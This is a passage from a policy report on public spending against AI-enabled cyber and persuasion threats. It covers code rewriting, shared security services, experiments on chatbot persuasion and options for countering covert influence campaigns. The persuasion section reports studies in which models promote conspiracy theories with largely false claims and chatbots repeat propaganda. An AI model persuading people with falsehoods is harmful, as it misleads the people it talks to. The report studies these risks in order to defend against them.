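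The Great Refactor, a 2025 proposal by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry, would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust by 2030. They put the cost at about $100 million, or a dollar a line, which would be much cheaper than paying programmers to do it by hand.

The speed now looks plausible. In 2026 the developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, used AI to translate it from the language Zig to Rust in weeks. But they knew their own code well, had a large set of automated tests, and worked for Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025. Volunteers on a project with few tests would find it much harder to check that the new version behaves like the old one. A quick translation may also rely heavily on Rust's "unsafe" mode, which switches off some of Rust's protection.

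Google's experience with Android is a reason to be selective about rewriting old code. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of Android's security flaws that came from memory errors fell from 76 to 24 percent, mainly because programmers wrote new code in safer languages. They left most of the old code alone, reasoning that people had already found many of its flaws. AI weakens this argument by finding flaws that people have missed for decades, but some of those are not memory errors. One flaw that TechRadar describes survived for 21 years because two security settings conflicted, and a faithful translation into Rust would have copied it.

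The Institute for Progress, the American think tank that published the Great Refactor, expects slow government purchasing to delay the use of automatically rewritten code in critical infrastructure. It also warns against buying too early, since methods that are far too expensive today may become affordable as models improve. A sensible start would be to rewrite a few widely used programs that handle data from untrusted sources, have outside experts attack the results, and change the purchasing rules in the meantime. At $25 million a year, the whole proposal would be worth funding even with a modest chance of success.

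### Old equipment and Estonia's list

Some equipment must be replaced because its manufacturer no longer supplies patches. The United States has about 10,000 water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people each, and about 1,800 rural hospitals. At an assumed $500,000 per utility and $5 million per hospital, replacing their worst equipment would cost $14 billion, or $1.4 billion a year over ten years.

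The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows why hospitals should not replace machines that they could patch instead. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and cost the health service an estimated £92 million. Most of the infected computers ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, but the hospitals had not installed the necessary patch, which Microsoft had released two months earlier. If a working scanner can't be patched, a hospital can often keep using it fairly safely for several more years by disconnecting it from the internet and the rest of the network.

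No government can replace everything at once, so it needs a way to choose. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues), written by Estonian officials and the technology company Nortal, proposes one. The state would name the few functions that must not fail, called the Minimum Viable State, and fix the list in law. A function would belong on the list only if losing it for minutes or hours would directly endanger life, public order, the financial system or the state itself, and if it could not acceptably run at reduced capacity. Examples include emergency lines, control of the electricity grid and water supply, and population registers.

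Tax collection, ports and the wider health system are in a second tier, which can run at reduced capacity for hours or days. Small businesses and local government offices are in a third, which only has to meet basic standards. Raieste and colleagues want to cap the top tier, because every ministry will want its own systems in it.

Raieste and colleagues also treat a fallback as worthless until someone has used it. In 2017 Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 identity cards because of a flaw in their chips. Public services kept running because people had other ways to prove who they were. For the top tier, Raieste and colleagues would let the regulator suspend an unsafe system or force its operator to switch to a tested fallback, much as an aviation regulator can ground aircraft.

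These are recommendations rather than Estonian law, and Nortal, which builds digital systems for governments, could profit from them. The list is still a good way to decide which systems to replace first. A water utility would replace its pump controls before its billing system, even if the billing system is older.

### Shared security services

A small utility can't hire enough people to watch its network day and night, but one provider can watch the networks of hundreds of utilities. The provider can also install patches, set up strong login checks and send specialists to help after a break-in.

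Such services would cost about $1.2 billion a year, assuming $100,000 for each of the 11,800 hospitals and utilities above. If the average successful attack does $10 million of harm, including harm to patients and neighbours, the service pays for itself when it cuts an organisation's yearly chance of such an attack by one percentage point.

The evidence is encouraging but not rigorous. CISA offers free scans that look for known flaws in machines connected to the internet, and says organisations typically cut their exposure by 40 percent in the first year. That figure has no comparison group, so some organisations might have improved anyway. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme requires members to install updates for serious flaws within 14 days. The government says organisations with the scheme's controls make 92 percent fewer insurance claims, but careful organisations are more likely to join.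 A government could learn much more by offering a new service to randomly chosen utilities first and comparing them with those still waiting.

Current funding is far below $1.2 billion. In 2025 the US government stopped paying for a centre that helped about 18,000 state and local bodies with security. Charities can't fill the gap. The Paris Peace Forum lists a $100 million pledge from Craig Newmark Philanthropies in 2022 and expected awards of at least $3.5 million this year from an international fund for non-profit security groups.

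A shared provider can also spread an attack. In 2021 criminals infected up to 1,500 businesses through a flaw in software from Kaseya, which other companies use to manage their clients' computers. The government should therefore use several providers, limit what each can do on its clients' machines and test the providers' security more strictly than the clients'.

### Backups and manual operation

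Some attacks will succeed whatever the government buys. Offline backups let an organisation rebuild its systems without paying a ransom, and manual procedures keep essential work going in the meantime. Attackers usually try to destroy backups first, so a copy that is always connected to the network may be gone when the organisation needs it.

In 2021, criminals locked most of the computers in Ireland's health service. They handed over the decryption key for free within a week, but restoring everything still took about four months. After a ransomware attack in 2019, the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro refused to pay and switched many of its plants to manual operation, partly by relying on workers who remembered the old methods. It lost tens of millions of dollars but kept producing.

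Backups, paper procedures and a yearly drill for the same 11,800 organisations would cost about $600 million a year, assuming $50,000 for each organisation. Managers will be tempted to skip the drill because it disrupts work and may embarrass them. A government that pays for backups should require a full restoration test and see the results.

### Ranking by the patch gap

The table ranks these purchases by how much they are likely to shorten the patch gap. The costs rest on the assumptions above.

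| Rank | Purchase | Effect on the patch gap | First results | Public cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared security services | Small organisations install patches sooner | Months | $1.2bn |
| 2 | Paid repair of open-source code | Patches become available sooner | Months | $50m–380m |
| 3 | Early access and the clearinghouse | Shorter only if people can keep up with repairs | Weeks | No separate budget |
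| 4 | Replacement of old equipment | Ends gaps that no patch can close | Years | $1.4bn |
| 5 | Rewriting of old code | Fewer flaws, but no faster repair of the rest | Years | $25m |
| 6 | Backups and manual operation | None | Months | $600m |

Shared services come first because the days after a flaw becomes public are the most dangerous. If a volunteer needs 60 days to write a patch, paying them might cut this to 14, saving 46 days before the flaw is public. A shared service that installed the patch at a utility within a week, rather than 32 days, would save only 25 days, but they would all fall after publication.

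If a day before publication is a tenth as dangerous as a day after it, the volunteer's 46 days are worth fewer than five of the utility's. But the days before publication will become more dangerous as more attackers get models that can find the same flaws. If they become half as dangerous as the days after, the volunteer's 46 days will be worth 23 of the utility's, almost as many as the shared service saves. The case for paying maintainers will grow stronger as open models improve.

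Backups rank last on this measure but should be among the first purchases, because they help against both attacks that use stolen passwords and attacks that exploit unknown flaws. Replacing equipment ranks low because it is slow and expensive, but it may be the only real fix for a pump controller on a list like Estonia's.

Everything in the table would cost $3.3 billion to $3.6 billion a year, about a quarter of what the US government sought for civilian cyber security in fiscal 2025. The largest uncertainty is whether shared services would cut a utility's delay from a month to a week. The government could write that target into the contracts, base part of providers' pay on how quickly they install serious patches, and check the results with its own scans.

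## How persuasive is AI, and what can public money do about it?

In written conversation, AI now changes people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do. But most of the change fades within months, and few people outside experiments choose to have such conversations. A government will probably get more from exposing covert campaigns and supporting sources people already use than from trying to answer every false message.

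### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and their final ratings averaged 9.4 points higher than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model.

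| Change to the model | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 points |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 points |

Tailoring arguments to the listener added very little to their persuasive effect. Picking the best of at least 12 replies raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so restricting access to the most powerful models won't keep persuasive AI away from a determined campaign.

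The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims. About 81 percent of these were accurate, but the changes that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate too. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of settings moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30 percent of the claims it produced were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because a model told to invent evidence was no more persuasive. A model pushed to make more claims may run out of accurate ones.

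The fact-based instruction doesn't make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the same instruction made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The competitive debaters who took part had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

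| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and tied with the coached debaters. The advantage may therefore be smaller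 in speech, because the AI can't speak as fast as it writes.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a control group, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation, whereas an AI conversation costs pennies.

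Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared within five months. The effects in the 2025 experiments also faded, with 36 to 42 percent left after one month. A campaign that wants to swing an election would therefore have to reach people shortly before they vote, or contact them repeatedly. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

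Changing people's opinions on policy also differs from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested AI on eight real British petitions. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, it showed that AI's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on behaviour, and that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act. Voters' choice of candidate may also be harder to change than their opinions on policy. In 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues reported that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, although similar chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

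### Does truth have an advantage?

If true arguments persuaded better than false ones, cheap AI persuasion would on balance leave people better informed. Early results were encouraging. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo argue with about 2,200 Americans against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop had not faded two months later. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the method to events that are still unfolding, when fewer facts are settled.

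But the same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 3,996 Americans were asked to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100.

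| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points |

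On average, true claims were not consistently more persuasive than false ones unless the model was told to be accurate. That instruction cut false persuasion by roughly two thirds and left debunking about as effective as before, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory it was meant to promote once it began to set out the facts. GPT-5.2 usually did this even without the instruction, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. The instruction is not a complete safeguard, because a model can still mislead by selecting true statements and leaving out context.

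Participants were poor judges of accuracy. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied. Participants in the conspiracy study rated GPT-4o as more informative when it promoted their theory than when it debunked it.

Debunking had a larger effect on other measures. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16 percent of people in the debunking group changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for the theory. In the experiment with the four newer models, participants also wrote mock social media posts. The share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after debunking, but rose by at most 9 points after hearing the case for it. The rise may have been smaller because people are more careful about what they say in public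 than about what they privately believe. The posts were not published, so these figures reflect only stated intentions.

Corrections also worked very well. After the unrestricted GPT-4o had raised belief by 13.6 points, a second conversation correcting its false claims lowered belief to 5.8 points below where it had started. But everyone who had been misled received the correction immediately, whereas outside an experiment most people who believe something false never see the correction.

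### Who gets the audience's attention?

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. For example, Gregory Eady and colleagues found that 1 percent of Twitter users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to posts from Russia's campaign during the 2016 American election. They found no measurable link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

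In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested how hard it is to find people who will talk to a political chatbot. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar for a conversation. Of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement, fewer than 1 percent said at least two things to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertisements.

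That comparison favours chatbots because of its assumptions. Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot keeps all of its experimental effect in the real world, while an advertisement keeps only 1 percent, the lowest guess among 12 experts. At the experts' median guess of 14 percent, an advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded, much less than the chatbot.

Newer models narrow the gap. In the 2025 study, chatbots and real campaign advertisements were about equally persuasive. In the 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which had 19,145 participants, chatbots raised support for a policy on immigrants' college fees by 20.3 percentage points, while an advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the increases were 13.6 points for chatbots and 5.9 for an advertisement, although the advertisement figure comes from an earlier sample. If chatbots are 1.5 to 2.3 times as persuasive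 as advertisements, as in these results, their cost would fall to between $21 and $49 per person, still several times the $7.

AI has also had less dramatic effects in real use than in the experiments. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied a petition website that added an AI tool. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) warns that committed partisans may not choose to talk to a chatbot that challenges them. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, predicts that most people will keep seeing little political news and that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. People may also resent campaigns that use AI to contact them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) examines such "AI penalties" by asking Americans and Britons to imagine a campaign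 contacting them. But in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that called itself an AI persuaded just as well as one that claimed to be human.

There are still reasons to worry about AI persuasion. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) points out that any one advertisement is a tiny share of the political messages a person sees in a lifetime, so the small effects of many messages could add up to a large one. Political campaigns already send billions of text messages in each American election cycle, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that both campaigns and covert operations now use AI to answer people who reply. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. A company that slanted its chatbot's answers could reach its users without paying for advertising, and they might never notice the slant.

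### Which side has the advantage?

The attacker and the defender are about equally strong in a single conversation because both can use the same models, but the defender is worse off across a whole population. In the conspiracy experiment, misled people's belief rose to 13.6 points above its starting level, and those who were then corrected ended 5.8 points below that starting level. Corrections would therefore have to reach about 70 percent of the misled people to return average belief to where it started.

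The defender also doesn't know who has been misled. Suppose an attacker holds a million such conversations in a country of 100 million adults. At $2.64 each, the cost of a paid conversation in the Meta test, the attacker would spend $2.6 million. To reach 70 percent of the misled people without knowing who they are, the government would have to talk to 70 million people. That would cost $185 million, for an offence-defence balance of about 1:70. This estimate leaves out the natural fading of beliefs, which helps the defender at no cost, and assumes that people would agree to talk.

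Defenders do much better when they already have an audience. An established broadcaster or a local election office can correct a rumour for its whole audience at once, while a stranger with fake accounts must first get noticed. So public money should go to measures that stop a campaign at its source or that use channels people already trust.

### Exposing covert campaigns

Investigators expose a campaign by showing that seemingly independent accounts or websites share an operator. In February 2024 Viginum, the French agency that watches for foreign digital interference, described a network of 193 websites that spread pro-Russian material. The sites produced almost no original content and had few readers. Once a campaign is exposed, platforms have grounds to remove its accounts and journalists know which sources to distrust.

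It often doesn't end the campaign. The network kept growing, and in 2025 the ratings company NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated its false stories about a third of the time when asked about them. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found in their own test that chatbots repeated such stories in only about 5 percent of answers, mostly on obscure topics with few reliable sources. The lower figure is probably closer to what ordinary users see. Even so, a website with hardly any readers can now reach people through a chatbot, which is a new reason to expose it.

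There is no good estimate of how much exposing influence campaigns changes what the public believes, but the work is cheap. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency started in 2022 with about 45 staff and roughly 100 million kronor ($10 million) a year, or about a dollar per resident. A team of 300 investigators, at an assumed $250,000 each, would cost $75 million a year.

Software can help find covert campaigns. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) calls for public research money for AI that spots synthetic media and coordinated accounts before they spread, but admits that current tools are not keeping up. Automatic detection is harder because covert posts are rare. Suppose one post in 1,000 belongs to a covert campaign, and a detector catches 90 percent of those posts while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. Out of a million posts, it would flag 900 correctly and 9,990 wrongly.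 A government that deleted every flagged post would mostly silence ordinary people, so a person should check each case before anyone acts.

### Proof of where content comes from

Cameras and editing programs can attach a signed record to a picture or video, showing who made it and how it has changed. The main open standard is Content Credentials. A broadcaster can use it to show that a clip is genuine, and an election office can do the same with its announcements. But many websites strip the record when someone uploads a file, and a forger can leave it off.

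K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues tested provenance records on about 600 people in the United States and Britain in 2023. The records made people more doubtful of deceptive media, but incomplete records also made them distrust honest media. Public money should therefore go first to signing official and news material correctly, at perhaps $20 million a year. Provenance records do little against persuasive conversation, because a signature can show who wrote a claim but not whether it is true.

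### Teaching people to spot manipulation

Short films can warn people about common persuasion tricks, such as false choices and scapegoating, before they encounter them. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed such films as YouTube advertisements. When tested within a day, viewers were about 5 percent better at recognising a trick, and each view cost about five cents. At that price, showing four films a year to each of 260 million American adults would cost about $52 million. The effect fades unless people get reminders, and critics have found that similar training sometimes makes people more suspicious of all claims, including true ones.

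The effects of school lessons seem to last longer. In the Indian state of Bihar, Priyadarshi Amar and colleagues ran a randomised trial with more than 13,500 pupils. Four classroom sessions made pupils better at telling true claims from false ones, and the improvement was still there four months later. If the lessons cost $25 per pupil in the United States, teaching one year group of 4 million would cost $100 million a year.

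Such lessons offer less protection against a persuasive chatbot. They teach people to notice emotional language and bad logic, but a chatbot persuades people by calmly presenting many plausible facts, which few can check during a conversation. It would help to also teach people to look up one claim before accepting the rest.

### AI fact-checking and rules for AI models

AI dialogues have the largest measured effects of any information defence, and their effect on belief in conspiracy theories has lasted at least two months. A million conversations would cost $2.4 million to $3.7 million at the recruitment prices Chen and colleagues paid. But the government would struggle to reach committed believers. It might do better to have doctors or librarians offer people who ask about a rumour a link to an AI dialogue.

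Accuracy matters more than usual here, because people can't tell when the model is wrong. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues found in 2024 that fact-checks by ChatGPT did not make people better at judging headlines overall, and that people believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labelled them false. A public service should show its sources and use a model whose answers independent fact-checkers have tested.

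Governments could also pay independent laboratories perhaps $20 million a year to test whether popular models will promote falsehoods on request, and to publish the results. Developers can build capable models that mostly refuse, as GPT-5.2 does, but 88.6 percent of the claims Gemini 3 Pro made in favour of conspiracy theories were false. The tests should also look for political slant in ordinary answers, because an assistant's owner could use it to persuade people covertly. Testing popular models would do nothing about small open models that a campaign has retrained for its own use.

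### Independent news and election offices

People who follow the news can compare a false claim with what they already know. Sacha Altay and colleagues paid more than 3,000 people in France and Germany to follow news accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks. The participants learned more about current events and became better at telling true stories from false ones. Reliable reporting also gives chatbots accurate sources to find on obscure topics.

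Paying 5,000 local reporters $100,000 each would cost $500 million a year. The US government gave public broadcasting close to that amount each year before Congress withdrew two years of funding, worth $1.1 billion, in July 2025. Most of the benefit of paying reporters, such as exposing corruption, would be unrelated to AI, so only part of the cost belongs in a budget for information defence.

Election offices deal with claims that are clearly true or false, such as what time the polls close. Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. An office with a known website, a staffed telephone line and contacts at local news outlets can rebut such a message within hours. In experiments in the United States and Brazil, John Carey and colleagues found that explaining election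 safeguards in advance increased confidence in the results and reduced belief in fraud. Giving $30,000 a year to each of about 10,000 American election offices would cost about $300 million a year.

| Purchase | What studies found | How long it lasted | Assumed public cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of covert campaigns | No good estimate of the effect on belief | Campaigns often return | $75m |
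| Signed official and news media | More doubt about fakes, and about some honest media | Unknown | $20m |
| Short films about manipulation | About 5 percent better recognition | Fades without reminders | $52m |
| School lessons for one year group | Better judgement of true and false claims | At least four months | $100m |
| Trial of AI dialogues | Belief in conspiracy theories down by about a fifth | At least two months | $5m |
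| Independent tests of AI models | An accuracy rule cut false persuasion by two thirds | As long as the developer keeps the rule | $20m |
| Local reporters | Better knowledge and judgement | Unknown | $500m |
| Election offices | More confidence in results | Uncertain | $300m |

The whole list would cost about $1.1 billion a year, or about $270 million without the reporters and election offices. I am wary of reading the table as a ranking, because the studies measured different things.

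### Can a state defend minds without controlling them?

An office that decides which messages are dangerous could use that power against critics of the government or spread propaganda of its own. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the US military had used fake accounts during the pandemic to turn Filipinos against China's Covid-19 vaccine. Other US officials were working at the time to expose fake accounts run by foreign powers.

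This objection helped to close most of the American offices. The State Department's Global Engagement Center had given $100,000 to the Global Disinformation Index, a British group, for work abroad. The group also rated American news sites for advertisers, and the ten it rated "riskiest" were all conservative or libertarian. Republicans accused the centre of helping to censor Americans, and it closed in December 2024 after Congress did not renew its mandate. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, and in April the State Department shut the centre's small successor. No other office was an obvious replacement. The German Marshall Fund's *When Robots Go Phishing* notes that Western cyber agencies have traditionally focused on technical attacks and not dealt with disinformation.

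As its defenders replied, the centre worked against foreign propaganda and had no power to remove anything. But an agency without that power can still do harm if its grants or warnings lead advertisers and platforms to act. The Supreme Court left the wider question open in June 2024 when it dismissed a case about officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts, finding that the plaintiffs had not shown standing.

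Viginum has tighter limits. It may study only publicly available content, and it looks for four things: a foreign actor, artificial or coordinated distribution, plainly false or misleading claims, and a threat to France's basic interests. A committee that includes a senior judge and outside experts reviews its work, and Viginum publishes technical evidence that journalists can check. It still reports to the prime minister's office, so its independence depends partly on who holds power. A government could strengthen that independence by giving the director a fixed term and letting parliament appoint the reviewers.

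Sweden's agency likewise deals only with foreign influence, but foreign and domestic influence are hard to separate. In 2022 it countered a campaign claiming that Swedish social services were kidnapping Muslim children. Both foreign extremists and parents in Sweden with real complaints about losing custody spread the claim. An agency can safely expose the foreign accounts, but if it tells the parents that they are spreading disinformation, it is taking sides in a domestic dispute.

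Content-neutral measures avoid much of this trouble. Signing a video, checking whether one operator runs 500 accounts, or requiring campaigns to name their funders doesn't involve judging who is right. School lessons can use examples from every side. Money for news can follow a fixed formula, based for example on the number of reporters or subscribers, so that ministers don't choose who gets it. Legislators can test a measure by asking whether it would still be acceptable if the other party ran it. A government chatbot that debunks claims would often fail that test on political subjects, though it might pass on vaccines or voting hours.

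Neutral measures also don't stop a campaign from misleading people under its real name with accurate facts. A democracy probably has to tolerate that and rely on opponents and journalists to reply.

The European Democracy Shield, a plan that the European Commission presented in November 2025, combines several of these measures. It includes a centre where member states share warnings about foreign manipulation, a network of independent fact-checkers, and support for media education and journalism. Membership of the centre is voluntary, which partly addresses fears of a central censor but also allows a government that benefits from a foreign campaign to stay out.

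## How should the money be divided among the three threats?

A government should divide its budget so that the last dollar it spends on each threat prevents the same expected loss. If the last dollar of cyber defence prevents $2 of loss and the last dollar of biological defence prevents only $1, moving a dollar from biology to cyber cuts the total loss by $1. The government can keep reducing the total loss by moving money until the last dollar prevents the same loss in both areas. A threat should get nothing if even its first dollar would prevent less loss than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

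### A worked example

Suppose that spending x a year against a threat leaves an expected yearly loss of

L·exp(−x/k)

Here L is the expected loss with no defence, and k measures how expensive defence is. Each halving of the loss costs about 0.7k. The next dollar spent reduces the expected loss by the remaining loss divided by k. The table uses made-up figures and a total budget of $50 billion a year. All amounts are in billions of dollars a year, except for the first dollar's return.

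| Threat | L | k | Loss avoided by the first dollar | Best spending | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100 | 20 | $5 | 28.8 | 23.6 |
| Cyber | 60 | 15 | $4 | 18.3 | 17.7 |
| Persuasion | 10 | 2 | $5 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

The best amount to spend on each threat is k·ln(L/(kr)), where r is the return on the last dollar. The three amounts add up to $50 billion when r is $1.18. Since the last dollar still returns more than a dollar, the government could justify spending about $56 billion in total.

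Persuasion gets less than 6 percent of the money, although the first dollar spent on it prevents as much loss as the first dollar spent on biology. Each additional $1.4 billion halves the remaining loss from persuasion, so a few billion dollars prevents most of it.

Biology gets the most money here, but the worst threat doesn't always get the most, and neither does the threat that most favours attackers. If k for biology were 200, the first dollar would avoid only 50 cents of loss. A government that stops spending when a dollar avoids less than a dollar of loss would then spend nothing on biology, even though biology would still cause the largest loss. In this formula, an attacker's advantage can raise or lower the return on defence spending, because it raises both L, as more attacks succeed, and k, as each attack costs more to stop.

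More effective defence against a threat can reduce its share of the budget. If biological defence becomes twice as effective, so that k falls to 10, biology's best share falls from $28.8 billion to $24.1 billion, while cyber gets $22.4 billion and persuasion $3.4 billion. With a total budget of only $10 billion, the same improvement would raise biology's share from $7.2 billion to $9.3 billion, because most of the loss would remain for the better defences to remove. The improvement raises biology's share when the total budget is below about $22 billion and lowers it when the total is higher.

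The split is also very sensitive to L. If the biological loss is ten times larger than assumed, biology should get 49.6 and cyber nothing. If it is a tenth as large, biology should get 7.7 and cyber 36.9, although the government would then do better to return about half the money. An error of this size is quite possible, since the highest and lowest quarters of forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey differed by a factor of at least 200 in their estimates of the chance of a human-caused epidemic.

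The amounts in the table include what the government and others already spend. If a private fund put $2 billion a year into biological defence, a government with $50 billion of its own should spend $27.9 billion on biology instead of $28.8 billion and move most of the $0.9 billion difference to cyber.

### Attackers who change targets

The rule assumes that the loss from a threat depends only on the money spent against it, but an attacker who can see the defences may attack somewhere else. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) models a defender facing such an attacker. In the simplest version, protecting one site does nothing for the others. The defender should first protect the site that offers the attacker the most, until it is no more attractive than the next one, and then protect both together.

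For example, suppose an attack on either of two ports would do $8 billion of damage without protection. Each $100 million spent on the first port halves the expected damage from an attack there, and each $200 million does the same at the second. With $600 million to spend and an attacker who picks a port at random, the equal-return rule gives the first port $267 million and the second $333 million. This leaves expected damage of $1.3 billion at the first and $2.5 billion at the second, so an attacker who can choose will attack the second. Giving the ports $200 million and $400 million leaves $2 billion at each, which is the smallest worst-case damage the government can achieve with this budget.

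Military theorists have long modelled similar problems as "Colonel Blotto" games, in which two commanders simultaneously divide their troops among several battlefields. Many of those games have only very complicated solutions. Powell's *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009) finds that the solution is always simple when the defender commits its resources before the attacker chooses where to strike. A government that publishes its budget is roughly in the defender's position.

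Substitution matters much more within each threat than between them. A ransomware gang can easily move from one hospital to another, but it's unlikely to switch to biological attacks. The government can therefore use the equal-return rule to divide money among the three threats, and then use Powell's approach to divide the cyber money among hospitals and utilities. Foreign states are an exception, because a state that finds other countries' networks too hard to enter may switch to covert persuasion.

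Powell also considers spending that protects every site at once, such as intelligence and border defence. Attackers can't avoid such spending by changing targets, and planners should add up its benefits across all three threats. In the worked example, an intelligence programme that cut each remaining loss by 3 percent would avoid $1.3 billion in losses a year, which would justify taking up to about $1.1 billion from the other defences to pay for it.

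Some threats are partly natural, and Powell's model covers these too. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) develops this case with an attacker who chooses how much effort to make. More defence can discourage the attacker by reducing the expected gain from an attack, but it can also lead the attacker to try harder to make up for the lower chance of success. A natural outbreak doesn't respond to defences in either way. This favours measures such as clean air, which would still be useful against ordinary disease if attackers found a way round them. Zhuang and Bier offer their model for general insight and doubt that anyone could estimate its inputs well enough to base a specific decision on it.

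Attackers can also benefit from seeing where the money goes. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, examines a defender who knows which sites are weak when the attacker does not. Extra protection helps a weak site but may also reveal its weakness to the attacker. A government could publish how much it spends on water utilities, for instance, without naming the ones that still need new pump controls.

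### Catastrophes that affect each other's value

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) uses numerical examples to show how very large programmes compete for the same income. In the simplest, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a future date. Averting either one costs 35 percent of consumption, both now and at that date. People would give up as much as 40 percent to avert one of them, so each project is worth doing on its own.

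| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 25 | −5.00 |
| One | 65 | 32.5 | −4.62 |
| Both | 42.25 | 42.25 | −4.73 |

It is best to avert exactly one of the two catastrophes. Paying for the first project makes people poorer, so they feel the cost of the second more. The threat of the other catastrophe also raises the value of the first project. People would give up 40 percent to avert the first catastrophe when both threaten, but 33 percent if it were the only threat, because they would then expect to be richer in the future.

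Starting with the most valuable project and working down the list can also lead to the wrong choice. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, a society that can avert only one of three catastrophes should avert the first. Averting all three is better than averting only the first, but averting only the second and third is best.

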